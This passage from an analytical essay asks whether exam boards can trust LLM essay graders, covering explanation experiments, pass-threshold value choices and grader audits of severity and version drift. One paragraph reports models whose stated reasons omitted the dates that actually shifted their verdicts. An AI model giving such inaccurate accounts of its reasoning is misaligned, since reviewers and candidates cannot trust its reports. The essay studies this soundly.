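| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this conclusion about traces. If traces only persuaded, they should have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, but acceptance of right answers rose by 15 points and acceptance of wrong ones by 2. In a separate table of directly measured rates, acceptance of wrong answers did not rise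 (54.2% without a trace and 54.0% with one). People who saw traces were also exactly as accurate as those who saw arguments on both sides.

The paper's measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, supports the same conclusion. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. The researchers suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it implies that the other groups learned something from the explanations.

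The conclusion fits one-sided explanations somewhat better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points, but they also widened the gap. A board might still prefer arguments on both sides to a trace. People were equally accurate overall with either, but those who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers, and a board employs checkers mainly to catch wrong answers.

Any of these differences could be due to chance. Each condition produced only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so two equally good kinds of explanation could easily differ by 10 points. The rise from 61% to 76% is less likely to be an accident, but the changes in acceptance of wrong answers could all be noise.

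The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They called 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful but only 56.5% of the traces, although the traces were the only text the model had produced while reaching its answer. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 45% of the answers with traces were wrong when people found the trace helpful, and 56% when they did not. For one-sided explanations, the figures were 49% and 53%. An unhelpful trace was therefore a weak sign of a wrong answer, but people's opinion of a one-sided explanation gave almost no indication of whether the answer was wrong. Most automated graders' rationales resemble the one-sided explanations.

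### Performance and trust across many studies

Single experiments of this size are noisy, so it helps to combine many of them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) in which people chose between two options. To isolate the effect of explanations, it compares people who received AI advice with an explanation to people who received the advice alone. Across the 7,706 participants in this comparison, those with explanations did better by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the used-car experiment, one standard deviation in participants' accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would be about one more correct decision in every hundred.

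Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor random assignment, and found an effect of 0.28 in the high-risk studies but only a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the low-risk ones. By contrast, people who received both advice and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who received no help. The two comparisons draw on different sets of studies, but most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

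Haag's studies covered displays of how much each input feature contributed, examples of similar cases, and descriptions of what input change would have altered the output. They did not test written arguments like a grader's rationale. Written explanations might do more. The gain of about three points in the used-car experiment is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, although it came from greater acceptance of the advice.

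Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They call this "weak" in one place and "moderate" in another, but it is weak by their own scale, and explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied considerably between studies, most of which concerned older kinds of AI than language models.

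These two results concern different outcomes. Haag's measure of performance compares people's decisions with the correct ones, so performance falls when an explanation leads someone into a mistake. Most of the studies in Atf and Lewis's analysis measured trust with questionnaires, on which a person who trusts a bad system scores as highly as one who trusts a good system. If the board surveyed its examiners and found that rationales had increased their trust in the grader, it would still have to count the wrong grades they caught to find out whether that trust was justified.

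A standard formula converts Atf and Lewis's correlation between explanations and trust to about 0.4 on Haag's scale, more than four times the effect on performance. That is roughly the pattern one would expect if explanations reassured people more than they informed them. But the comparison is loose, because a correlation does not show that the explanations caused the trust, and the two analyses cover different systems and tasks.

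### What helps people notice errors

In the experiment with Theta, links to sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, which explanations failed to do. People who opened a link correctly judged 37% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open any. Some of this difference may be due to the kind of person who opens links. The sources in the experiment were also all real and mostly accurate. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

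For a grader, the closest equivalent to a source is the student's script. A rationale could give the line number for every alleged fault, so that an examiner can go straight to the passage. This would help only if the examiner looked, and a persuasive paragraph beside the line numbers may make that less likely. When Kim and colleagues added explanations to responses that already had links, acceptance of wrong answers went back up from 68% to 77%.

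People also noticed some contradictions. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the difference might be due to the three questions themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. A board could use it to flag a rationale that praises an essay under every criterion and then fails it.

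Agreement between several assessments is a more misleading cue. In the used-car experiment, some participants saw two further verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and one only on the written specifications. Mishra and colleagues selected the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these two verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the advice was right, but participants treated it as confirmation. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them made no difference.

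An examiner could make the same mistake with a rationale divided into criteria. If one general impression lies behind every score, as in the models that Huang and colleagues examined, four paragraphs criticizing an essay's content, structure, vocabulary and grammar may be little more than one judgment repeated, even though they look like four reasons to fail it. The same caution applies to showing examiners that two runs of one model gave the same mark.

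The best evidence that explanations can inform comes from a small user study by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Trust*. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how much one member of an online community trusted another, based on the trust relationships among other members. Each question appeared twice, once without a language model's step-by-step reasoning and once with it. With the reasoning, accuracy was 28.97% higher and confidence 24.73% higher. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases, but the effect is large either way.

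This task differs from reviewing a grade because Wang and colleagues hid the model's final answer to make people read carefully, so participants had no verdict to accept or reject. They also compared people who saw the reasoning with people who had no help, which is the comparison with the large effect in Haag's analysis. Participants may have improved mostly because they could infer the model's answer from the reasoning, and a group that saw only the answer might have done equally well. Hiding the verdict is still worth trying in marking. A board could give examiners the grader's notes on an essay, with line numbers but no mark, and have them decide the mark.

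### From lay people to examiners

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online workers, and half of the 22 listed this as a limitation. The used-car experiment excluded professional dealers and appraisers. Trained examiners might do better, mainly because they can check the claims in a rationale. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, whose work Mishra and colleagues discuss, argue that explanations are most useful when people can use them to confirm or reject an answer. Palod and colleagues designed their study so that participants mostly could not do this. But an examiner who reads that a candidate ignored the opposing view can check whether the essay discusses it. On matters of judgment, such as whether an ending is abrupt, the examiner is closer to the position of the lay participants.

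Some evidence suggests that how well people check answers or advice depends on what they already know. Used-car buyers who knew more about cars rejected more of the wrong advice. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they already knew how to solve a problem judged 80% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer. That fell to 77% with a one-sided explanation, 64% with a trace, and 62% with arguments on both sides. People who could not solve the problem improved with every kind of explanation. The explanations that helped novices may therefore distract people who can judge the work themselves. But the study must have included few such people, because the researchers had recruited people who were unlikely to know the answers.

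Other differences make the examiner's job harder. Between a quarter and a half of the answers in these experiments were wrong, whereas an examiner checking a grader that is wrong only 10% of the time may stop looking closely. Grading errors are also less clear-cut than the errors in the experiments, where answers were either right or wrong. If the pass mark is 20, an examiner who would have given an essay 21 may read a sensible case for 19, accept it as a reasonable mark, and fail the candidate.

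Research on marking often describes human review of a model's grades without measuring how well the reviewer does it. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) treats the model's scores as proposals and leaves the instructor responsible for the final grade. *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Miliou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades short answers, highlights the words that influenced each grade, and sends uncertain cases to a teacher. In a test on 180 answers, it sent 16.1% to teachers, and these included 75% of the large grading errors. How many of those errors a teacher would correct depends on whether the highlighted words and the proposed grade make them easier to see or easier to accept.

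*Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) compares the instructor's grades with the model's and treats inconsistencies as possible signs of bias, including the instructor's own. This method does not require anyone to judge a rationale.

In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), some students were happy to use an automated grader for practice but wanted a person to verify grades that counted. They presumably wanted someone who would notice mistakes. A reviewer who approves any grade that comes with a well-written explanation would not meet that need, and would also undermine any law that relies on human review to protect candidates.

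An exam board can test how explanations affect its own examiners. It could take essays whose correct grades a senior panel has already settled, attach wrong grades to some of them, and have the automated grader write a rationale for every grade. Examiners would then review the essays under randomly assigned conditions: with the grade alone, with the rationale, with arguments for and against, or with notes and no grade. The board would count the wrong grades they caught and the correct ones they overturned. To detect a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of errors caught, it would need roughly 400 judgments of wrong grades in each condition. That is far more than Palod and colleagues had, but a national exam board could easily collect that many.

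Until it has such figures, the board has reason to show examiners the grader's mark and rationale only after they have recorded their own. Raees and Papangelis list several measures that improved appropriate reliance in experiments, including second opinions and interfaces that force people to think before they accept advice. New Zealand's practice of re-marking scripts blind goes further. Independent marking costs more per script than reading a rationale, so the board could not afford to check as many essays, but each check would give it an opinion that the grader could not have influenced.

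## What disclosing a grader's values can show

An examiner and an automated grader can identify the same features in an essay and still give it different marks because they value those features differently. Checking the grader's reasons will not settle that disagreement, so the board has to decide which values its marks should reflect. Publishing those values is the second possible ground for trusting a grader.

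### Where values enter a grade

The mark scheme for the GCSE story gives up to 24 marks for content and organisation and up to 16 for technical accuracy. A story that earns 18 and 3 gets 21, and passes if the pass mark is 20. If the exam board had split the 40 marks equally, the same story would have earned 15 and 3.75, a total of 18.75, and failed. No test of the marking could show which split is right, because the board is deciding how much spelling should matter compared with ideas. The board makes a similar choice when it decides what counts as quality, for instance whether to reward a story for breaking the usual form.

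A board also has to decide which mistakes are worse. A wrongful fail harms the candidate, while a wrongful pass harms people who rely on the certificate and sometimes the candidate too, who may start a course they cannot follow. Philosophers of science discuss such choices in terms of inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

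For a grader, the hypothesis is that an essay deserves to pass. Let p be the chance that it does, and suppose the board considers a wrongful pass three times as bad as a wrongful fail. If a wrongful fail costs 1 unit and a wrongful pass costs 3, then:

expected cost of passing the essay = 3 × (1 − p)

expected cost of failing the essay = p

Passing is the better choice when 3 × (1 − p) is less than p, that is, when p is above 75%. The threshold would be 25% if the board thought a wrongful fail was three times as bad as a wrongful pass, and 50% if it thought the two were equally bad.

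If 1,000 of the board's 10,000 essays each have a 60% chance of deserving a pass, passing them all would produce about 400 wrongful passes, and failing them all about 600 wrongful fails. A board that wanted as many correct results as possible would pass them. But if a wrongful pass is three times as bad as a wrongful fail, passing them does 1,200 units of harm and failing them does 600, so the board should fail them and accept 200 more mistakes. Choosing a grader for its accuracy alone is therefore also a value judgment, since it treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

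Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, whose objections Douglas discusses in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, held that scientists need not weigh the consequences of error and can leave that to the people who use the science. A grader could do this by reporting "60%" and letting the board set the threshold. Rudner had already answered an earlier form of this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is, and so must still weigh the consequences of being wrong. That is true, but less may be at stake in estimating the probability than in setting the threshold. An estimate that is wrong by one or two points would change few results, whereas moving the threshold from 50% to 75% would fail all 1,000 candidates.

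Douglas's better reply is that scientists take inductive risks long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. The people who use the conclusion never see those choices. In marking, someone has to decide whose marks the developers should treat as correct, and whether to read an odd sentence as irony or as a mistake. A generous reading raises the 60% before the board applies any threshold. Still, a board would benefit from separating the estimate from the threshold, because it could then see and change at least one of its value choices. Graders that return only a mark, such as 19, do not allow this, and their tendency to be harsh or lenient near the pass mark works as a threshold that nobody chose.

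### What a board can publish

The obvious things to publish are the rubric, the weights and the pass mark, which many boards already publish for human marking. For an automated grader, the list also includes the operator's instructions to the model. In the study of physics marking, the researchers told the model to award marks strictly. If the model obeys, this instruction makes wrongful fails more likely and wrongful passes less likely. A student who had read only the mark scheme would not know about the instruction.

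Some developers also publish statements of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Under both, models should be honest and avoid flattery, which matters in a grader. But these documents are general and don't specify how many marks a sixteen-year-old should lose for a spelling mistake. The developer can also revise its statement without asking the board.

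Publishing everything to everyone may not be wise. In *A Taxonomy of Transparency in Science* (2022), the philosopher Kevin Elliott distinguishes kinds of transparency by features such as purpose, audience, content, timing and dangers. Candidates need the criteria before the exam so that they can prepare. Seeing the exact instructions to the model might help some of them game it, as the candidates who padded their essays did, so the board could show the instructions to outside auditors instead. It should still tell candidates about any instruction that changes the standard, such as one to mark strictly.

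### Why open values might support trust

Irzik and Kurtulmus, in *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, distinguish two levels of warranted trust. For basic trust, scientists must do reliable research and report it honestly, and the public must have good reasons to think they have. Enhanced trust also requires that, where the public's welfare is at stake, scientists handle inductive risks in line with the public's view of them, and that the public have reason to believe they do.

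They illustrate the difference with two teaching assistants who supervise exams in separate rooms. Each reports a student for cheating. You trust both to be honest and competent, but you worry most about accusing an innocent student. One assistant shares that worry, while the other cares more about catching every cheat. You would be more willing to act on the first assistant's report. Similarly, a university that fears admitting unprepared students has more reason to act on a pass from a board that uses a 75% threshold than on one from a board that uses 25%, even if both boards mark equally well. The university can only make this distinction if the boards disclose their thresholds.

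Irzik and Kurtulmus count goodwill as part of trust, and a model may have none. A board can still use their two extra conditions, because people at the board choose the threshold and can answer for it.

In *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, Metzen finds four arguments for disclosure in this literature. They are that disclosure lets people trust the experts whose values suit them, can show that values influenced the work only in legitimate ways, helps advisers stay neutral by leaving the choice of values to those they advise, and lets critics find and correct bad choices. Metzen points out that some of these arguments require more work than others. Some need mere transparency, which means only making the information available. Others need publicity, which means explaining it so that the audience can understand and assess it, or accountability, which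 also means responding to criticism.

An exam board that posts its model's instructions on a website is only being transparent. To meet the standard of publicity, it would have to explain that a 75% threshold fails some candidates who probably deserve to pass. To be accountable, it would have to answer teachers who object to the threshold and be willing to change it.

### Objections to openness, and whose values should count

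In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, John denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be transparent, open, sincere or honest. According to Metzen, one of his worries is that many people have a false picture of how science works. If they think good science is free of values, honest disclosure makes good scientists look corrupt to them. A candidate who thinks marks are simply facts about essays might likewise take a published threshold as proof that the board rigged the exam.

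Schroeder raises a related objection that if people cannot trace how the disclosed values affected a result, disclosure is little more than a warning and gives them a reason to distrust the result. This is a serious problem in climate science, where a single projection can involve a great many choices. An exam board is in a better position because it can recalculate last year's results with a threshold of 50% and publish how many more candidates would have passed. It can do the same for a different split between content and accuracy. People could understand those numbers without understanding the model.

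Disclosing a grader's values can also change them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whom Metzen discusses, argues that experts who must justify themselves to outsiders may start to prefer actions that are easy to justify. A board under that pressure might shift marks from a distinctive voice, which only a good reader can recognise, to spelling, which it can defend to any parent. Disclosure may even make people behave worse. Research on conflicts of interest suggests that advisers sometimes feel freer to give biased advice once they have warned their clients of the conflict. Similarly, staff who had announced that their grader was strict might feel less need to correct it.

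Even if disclosure works, the board still has to decide whose values to use. Schroeder, in *Democratic Values*, rejects both transparency and matching values as foundations for public trust, and argues that scientists who need to appeal to values should use democratic ones, roughly those of the public or its representatives. Le Bihan (2023), in *How to Not Secure Public Trust in Science*, replies that democratic values will not be enough to secure trust, because of polarization and marginalization. This objection has force for exams, because most of the public might want heavy penalties for non-standard grammar, which would mainly hurt candidates who grew up speaking a dialect or another language.

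People's interests also depend on their position. In Britain's controversy over the MMR vaccine, which Irzik and Kurtulmus use as their main case, some parents weighed the risks to their own child while officials weighed the risks to everyone. Similarly, a candidate whose essay has a 60% chance of deserving a pass has reason to want a low threshold, while a university may want a high one. A candidate who rejects the board's threshold can still have basic trust in the board, believing that it marks reliably and reports the results honestly. To settle the threshold, the board could use what Irzik and Kurtulmus call a hybrid forum, in which experts and a small, representative group of citizens discuss a question for several days or weeks. Its members should include people who have failed the exam.

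### What disclosure did to trust in experiments

Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, tested whether scientists lose trust by disclosing their values. American adults read a slide by a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, about bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics. Some versions began with a statement that economic growth, or public health, should be a top national priority. In the first experiment, with 494 people, Spence concluded that the chemical does or does not harm people. In the second, with 482, Spence recommended more regulation or less. Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the changes compared with a Spence who disclosed no values:

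| Value disclosed | Spence assessed the science | Spence recommended a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −0.89 | −1.05 |
| Public health | −0.46 | −0.27 (not significant) |

Trust did not rise significantly in any subgroup, even when participants shared Spence's values. Among participants who put public health first, trust in Spence fell by 0.92 points when Spence stated the same priority and concluded that the chemical was harmful, but by a statistically insignificant 0.19 points when Spence stated that priority and concluded that it was harmless. Participants seem to have suspected bias when the conclusion matched the stated value. A board might face the same suspicion if it said it worried most about wrongful passes and then failed more candidates than usual.

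The loss of trust did not appear in a larger replication. Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, showed the slides about the science to 988 Americans and used a validated scale of trustworthiness. Spence's average rating was 5.05 without a disclosure and 4.94 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143). Which value Spence disclosed mattered more. Spence scored about 0.6 points higher when favouring public health than when favouring growth (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 0.8). Whether participants shared Spence's values made no significant difference once the researchers adjusted for which value Spence had disclosed. They suggest that the pandemic may have accustomed people to scientists talking about protecting health. Their sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, so the results might differ among the general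 public.

Spence's conclusion affected people's ratings much more than disclosure did. People rated Spence 0.99 points lower for finding the chemical harmless than for finding it harmful. A candidate's trust in a board may similarly depend more on whether they passed than on anything the board publishes.

In both studies, the disclosure was a single line about national priorities that did not explain how those priorities had affected the conclusion. In Metzen's terms, the researchers tested mere transparency. A board that explained its threshold and showed what difference it made might get a better or worse reception.

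A board should not use these ratings to decide what to disclose. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it, so an organisation that only wanted more trust would have a reason to lie. Disclosure can be useful even when it lowers trust. A candidate who trusts the grader less after learning that it penalises dialect heavily has probably understood it better.

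### Whether the grader applies the published values

All these arguments assume that the published values are the ones actually used. People who publish their values might be lying or mistaken about themselves. An automated grader's operative values, meaning the ones its marks reflect, can also differ from the published ones because the board writes the rubric and a model applies it.

Recent measurements show that the values a grader applies can differ from the ones disclosed. Authorship labels swayed the judges that Tapwal and colleagues tested, even when the judges used a rubric that did not mention authorship. Han and colleagues' model penalised inferences that human evaluators valued. Models can also differ in severity under the same rubric, so a published rubric does not show whether a grader will tend to mark too harshly or too leniently.

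The published weights may have little effect on a grader that, like the models Huang and colleagues examined, seems to score every criterion from one general impression. The story that deserves 18 out of 24 for content and 3 out of 16 for accuracy should pass with 21. If poor spelling lowers the grader's general impression to 40%, the grader might give 9.6 for content and 6.4 for accuracy, and the story would fail with 16. Spelling would have decided the result even though the published weights give content 60% of the marks. A commercial grader may separate the criteria better than those models did, but a board should check before it promises candidates that content counts for more than spelling.

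A developer's statement is even weaker evidence of how a model marked a particular essay. The developers of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku publicly commit to honest models, yet in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiments, neither model's reasons mentioned the dates that had shifted its verdicts. The models were not necessarily lying, since a model may be unable to report what influenced it. In that case, it could follow its developer's rule on honesty as well as it can and still give a false account of its marking. Newer models may behave better, but a board would have to establish that by testing them rather than by reading a newer statement.

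A grader's operative values can be estimated from its marks alone. To test the weights, examiners could add spelling errors to 300 essays, changing nothing else, until they agree that each essay should lose four marks for accuracy. If the grader applies the mark scheme, its accuracy marks will fall by about four and its content marks will not change. To test the threshold, ten senior examiners could independently decide whether each of a set of borderline scripts should pass. If the share who would pass a script is a fair estimate of its chance of deserving a pass, a grader that follows the 75% rule should fail scripts that six of the ten would pass and pass scripts that eight would.

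These tests need a published standard. Without stated weights, nobody could tell whether a loss of four marks for bad spelling was a fault or what the board intended. Disclosed values give the board and its critics a standard to test the grader against, but they are not evidence that the grader will meet it.

### Value choices that look technical

Critics often complain that automated decisions make disputed value choices look technical, as Véliz and colleagues did about programs that recommend chemotherapy. In marking, such a choice might be a number in a settings file, such as the confidence level below which a script goes to a human examiner. An engineer may set that number to fit the budget for examiners, but it also determines which candidates get a second reading.

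The problem predates computers. Douglas notes that scientists usually take their standard of statistical significance from the tradition of their field or from a software package, although a stricter standard produces fewer false alarms and more missed dangers. Rudner warned that scientists who make such decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" leave part of their method out of control. Human examiners who give borderline candidates the benefit of the doubt also seldom write down a threshold. Automation makes an unexamined choice more consequential, because one setting can affect all 10,000 essays, but it also makes the choice easier to record.

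A legal proposal for American public agencies could be adapted for this purpose. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) reports that federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, several hundred of them "high-impact". He proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system behind an administrative action, documenting its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

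An exam board's dossier should also have a page for value choices. The entry for the threshold would give the 75% figure, the reason for it, the names of those who approved it, the alternatives they rejected and the number of candidates each alternative would have passed. A critic could then object to the choice without first having to discover it. The record would have to be short. Caputo describes how a recent change to one number in an American air-quality standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble, and argues that piling up procedures has made government harder to understand.

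Caputo also wants a test for when a model update changes the rule the model applies, so that the agency must go through a formal process first. A board would need the same protection. If a new version of its grader passed essays that had a 60% chance of deserving a pass, the 1,000 candidates in the earlier example would all pass instead of failing, even though nobody had changed the mark scheme.

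## What a record of past grading can show

The third possible ground for trust is the grader's evaluation record, on which the track-record argument for deference also depends. However, the board may be unable to tell from the record how many candidates its grader will wrongly fail, even if the headline figure is impressive.

### What the record has to contain

Suppose a vendor reports that its grader agreed with examiners on 90% of 1,000 essays. Before relying on that figure, the board would want to know which essays they were, how the examiners marked them, which version of the model graded them, and how the results differed between groups of candidates.

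The essays should be a random sample of the kind of work the grader will mark. They should also be new to the model, which may have seen published work in training. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 papers from the previous year by their titles alone, and named the right first author in all 27 cases where it gave a name. An older version, Opus 4.6, stated in 11 reviews that it recognised the paper. It favoured accepting all 11, compared with about five expected from its usual rates, but the conference had rejected three of them. A board can avoid this by testing on unpublished scripts.

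The examiners who supply the reference marks should not see the grader's marks. The record should also name the exact version of the model, its settings, the rubric and the instructions, because changing any of these can change the marks.

Results for separate groups matter because an average can hide large differences. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier test by Liu, Qi and Lu of a GPT-3.5 model trained to mark English essays. The test used 220 essays each from speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model was more lenient than human raters with all four groups, especially the German speakers, and met the reliability thresholds of the testing company ETS only for the Spanish speakers. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which used data from the California Science Test, reports that automated scorers tended to undermark English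 learners who knew as much as other students but expressed it differently. On essays for a French language certificate, *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no overall bias by gender, language or task, but small biases by language and task where the human raters agreed only weakly. These results vary, so a board cannot assume that its own grader is fair to a group just because another grader was.

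### Two graders with the same ranking

Suppose a senior panel and two automated graders mark eight essays out of 40, with a pass mark of 20:

| Marker | Marks for the eight essays | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Senior panel | 15, 17, 19, 20, 21, 22, 24, 28 | 5 |
| Grader A | 16, 18, 20, 21, 22, 23, 25, 29 | 6 |
| Grader B | 12, 14, 16, 17, 18, 19, 21, 25 | 2 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both graders have a correlation of 1 with the panel because they put the essays in the same order with the same gaps between marks. But Grader A is one mark too lenient, while Grader B is three marks too harsh and fails three of the five candidates who should pass.

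Many studies of graders instead report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of scripts on which two markers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Plain kappa treats a one-mark disagreement the same as a fifteen-mark disagreement. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily, usually by squaring the difference. In the example, weighted kappa is 0.97 for Grader A and 0.76 for Grader B. Grader B's severity lowers its figure, but someone who saw only 0.76 could not tell whether the grader was harsh, lenient or erratic.

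Kappa can also look alarmingly low when nearly everyone gets the same result, which is why *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out. If an examiner and a grader each pass 95 candidates out of 100 and agree on 94 of the results, kappa is only 0.37, because they would have agreed on about 90 by chance. A board should therefore also ask for the number of wrong passes and wrong fails.

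Halo, the influence of a grader's general impression of an essay on its score for every criterion, needs a separate measure. Researchers predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the criterion's difficulty and the grader's severity, subtract the prediction from the actual score, then check whether the differences are correlated across criteria.

### Twelve models and 2,377 essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured all of these properties in twelve models from four companies, with the hypotheses and methods fixed in advance. Of the 2,377 essays, 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five criteria. The other 1,400 came from ASAP, a public collection of English essays that two trained raters had marked independently. Each model marked each essay at least three times, except for one that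 became unavailable before it could mark the English essays. The model fees came to about $460, so a board could easily afford a similar study.

On the ENEM essays, the models' correlations with the human marks were similar, all between .47 and .56. But Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a difference of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained raters differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of eleven models with one pair of raters exaggerates the contrast, but on a matched measure the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

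Sunkavalli then calculated how this would affect candidates if the pass mark were 600. Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest models, would have failed 56% of all candidates when the human marks passed them. The remedy is calibration, which at its simplest means comparing the model's marks with human marks on a set of essays and correcting every mark by the average difference. Calibrating on 100 human-marked essays reduced wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong.

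Across all the models, this correction reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and even ten human-marked essays reduced it to 167. Fitting a straight line reduced it to 154. A more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of marks, did worse (178) because it fitted quirks of the sample. A single correction may not be enough, partly because severity can depend on an essay's quality. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

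Marking each essay several times and averaging the results made the marks steadier, though most models were already quite consistent, but it did not make them accurate. Even with three marks averaged, the best model's error was smaller than the typical difference between the two trained raters on only one of the four English sets. If a grader gives 16, 17 and 18 to an essay that deserves 20, the average will stay at about 17 however many more times it marks the essay.

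Five comparisons between older and newer models on the ENEM essays produced these changes in the average mark:

| Change of model | Points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its results drop by 133 points, although its students wrote just as well as before. Calibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays removed this drop on average, with an error of no more than 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions would reveal four of the five shifts between versions at least 86% of the time, though detecting the smallest would take about 100.

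Several of Sunkavalli's hypotheses failed. Sunkavalli predicted that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with human marks. The correction changed a few places in the ranking, but no more than chance would. However, the test could have detected only large changes. Sunkavalli also predicted that a new version of a model could alter severity while agreement with human marks stayed the same, but agreement changed too in four of the five comparisons. Repeated marking was expected to make models as accurate as a second trained rater, but it did not.

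Sunkavalli regards it as an open question whether the models show more halo than trained raters. An initial comparison suggested that they did, but it used different exams. On the same essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two raters. Having a model score each criterion in a separate run roughly halved its halo, which is useful to a board that wants to report marks by criterion.

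The ENEM reference marks came from practice websites that published one set of scores per essay and no information about the markers, so some of the disagreement may come from the markers' errors. The models had to return scores without reasons, and newer models have since surpassed them. Neither collection recorded the candidates' backgrounds, so the audit could not test whether the models were fair to different groups.

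### How much accuracy depends on the task

A good record on one kind of work may be weak evidence of how well a grader will mark another, even within one subject. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, five models marked answers to GCSE, A-level and textbook questions. Their rankings of the answers correlated with the human ranking at 0.72 to 0.85 without the correct solution and 0.82 to 0.89 with it. The solution also cut the average error of the models' combined mark from 12.7% of the available marks to 8.3%, compared with 5.1% for individual human markers. Older AI models wrote the answers, so results on real students' work could be worse.

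The researchers also gave the models deliberately wrong reference solutions. The average error rose to 31.6%, and on five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks. A misprint in a mark scheme could therefore lower the marks of every candidate who answered correctly, whereas a human examiner would probably query it.

On short physics essays, the models' rankings had no detectable relationship to the human markers' ranking. The researchers then showed the models five sets of essays with their marks. The average error of the combined mark fell from about 13 marks out of 100 to 3.2, well below the 6.8 marks by which human markers differed from one another, but the ranking did not improve. After seeing the examples, the models apparently gave marks closer to the mid-sixties, where most essays fall, without getting better at identifying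 which essays deserved more. In the paper's example, five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a marker who gave them those marks in reverse order would match the average and the spread perfectly.

The human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either, with an average correlation of 0.05 between them, so the result is weak evidence that models cannot mark essays. Sunkavalli's models reached correlations of about 0.5 on essays of a different kind. The result does show, however, that a low average error is not enough, and that a model's success with calculations does not justify letting it mark essays.

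### Predicting which grades are right

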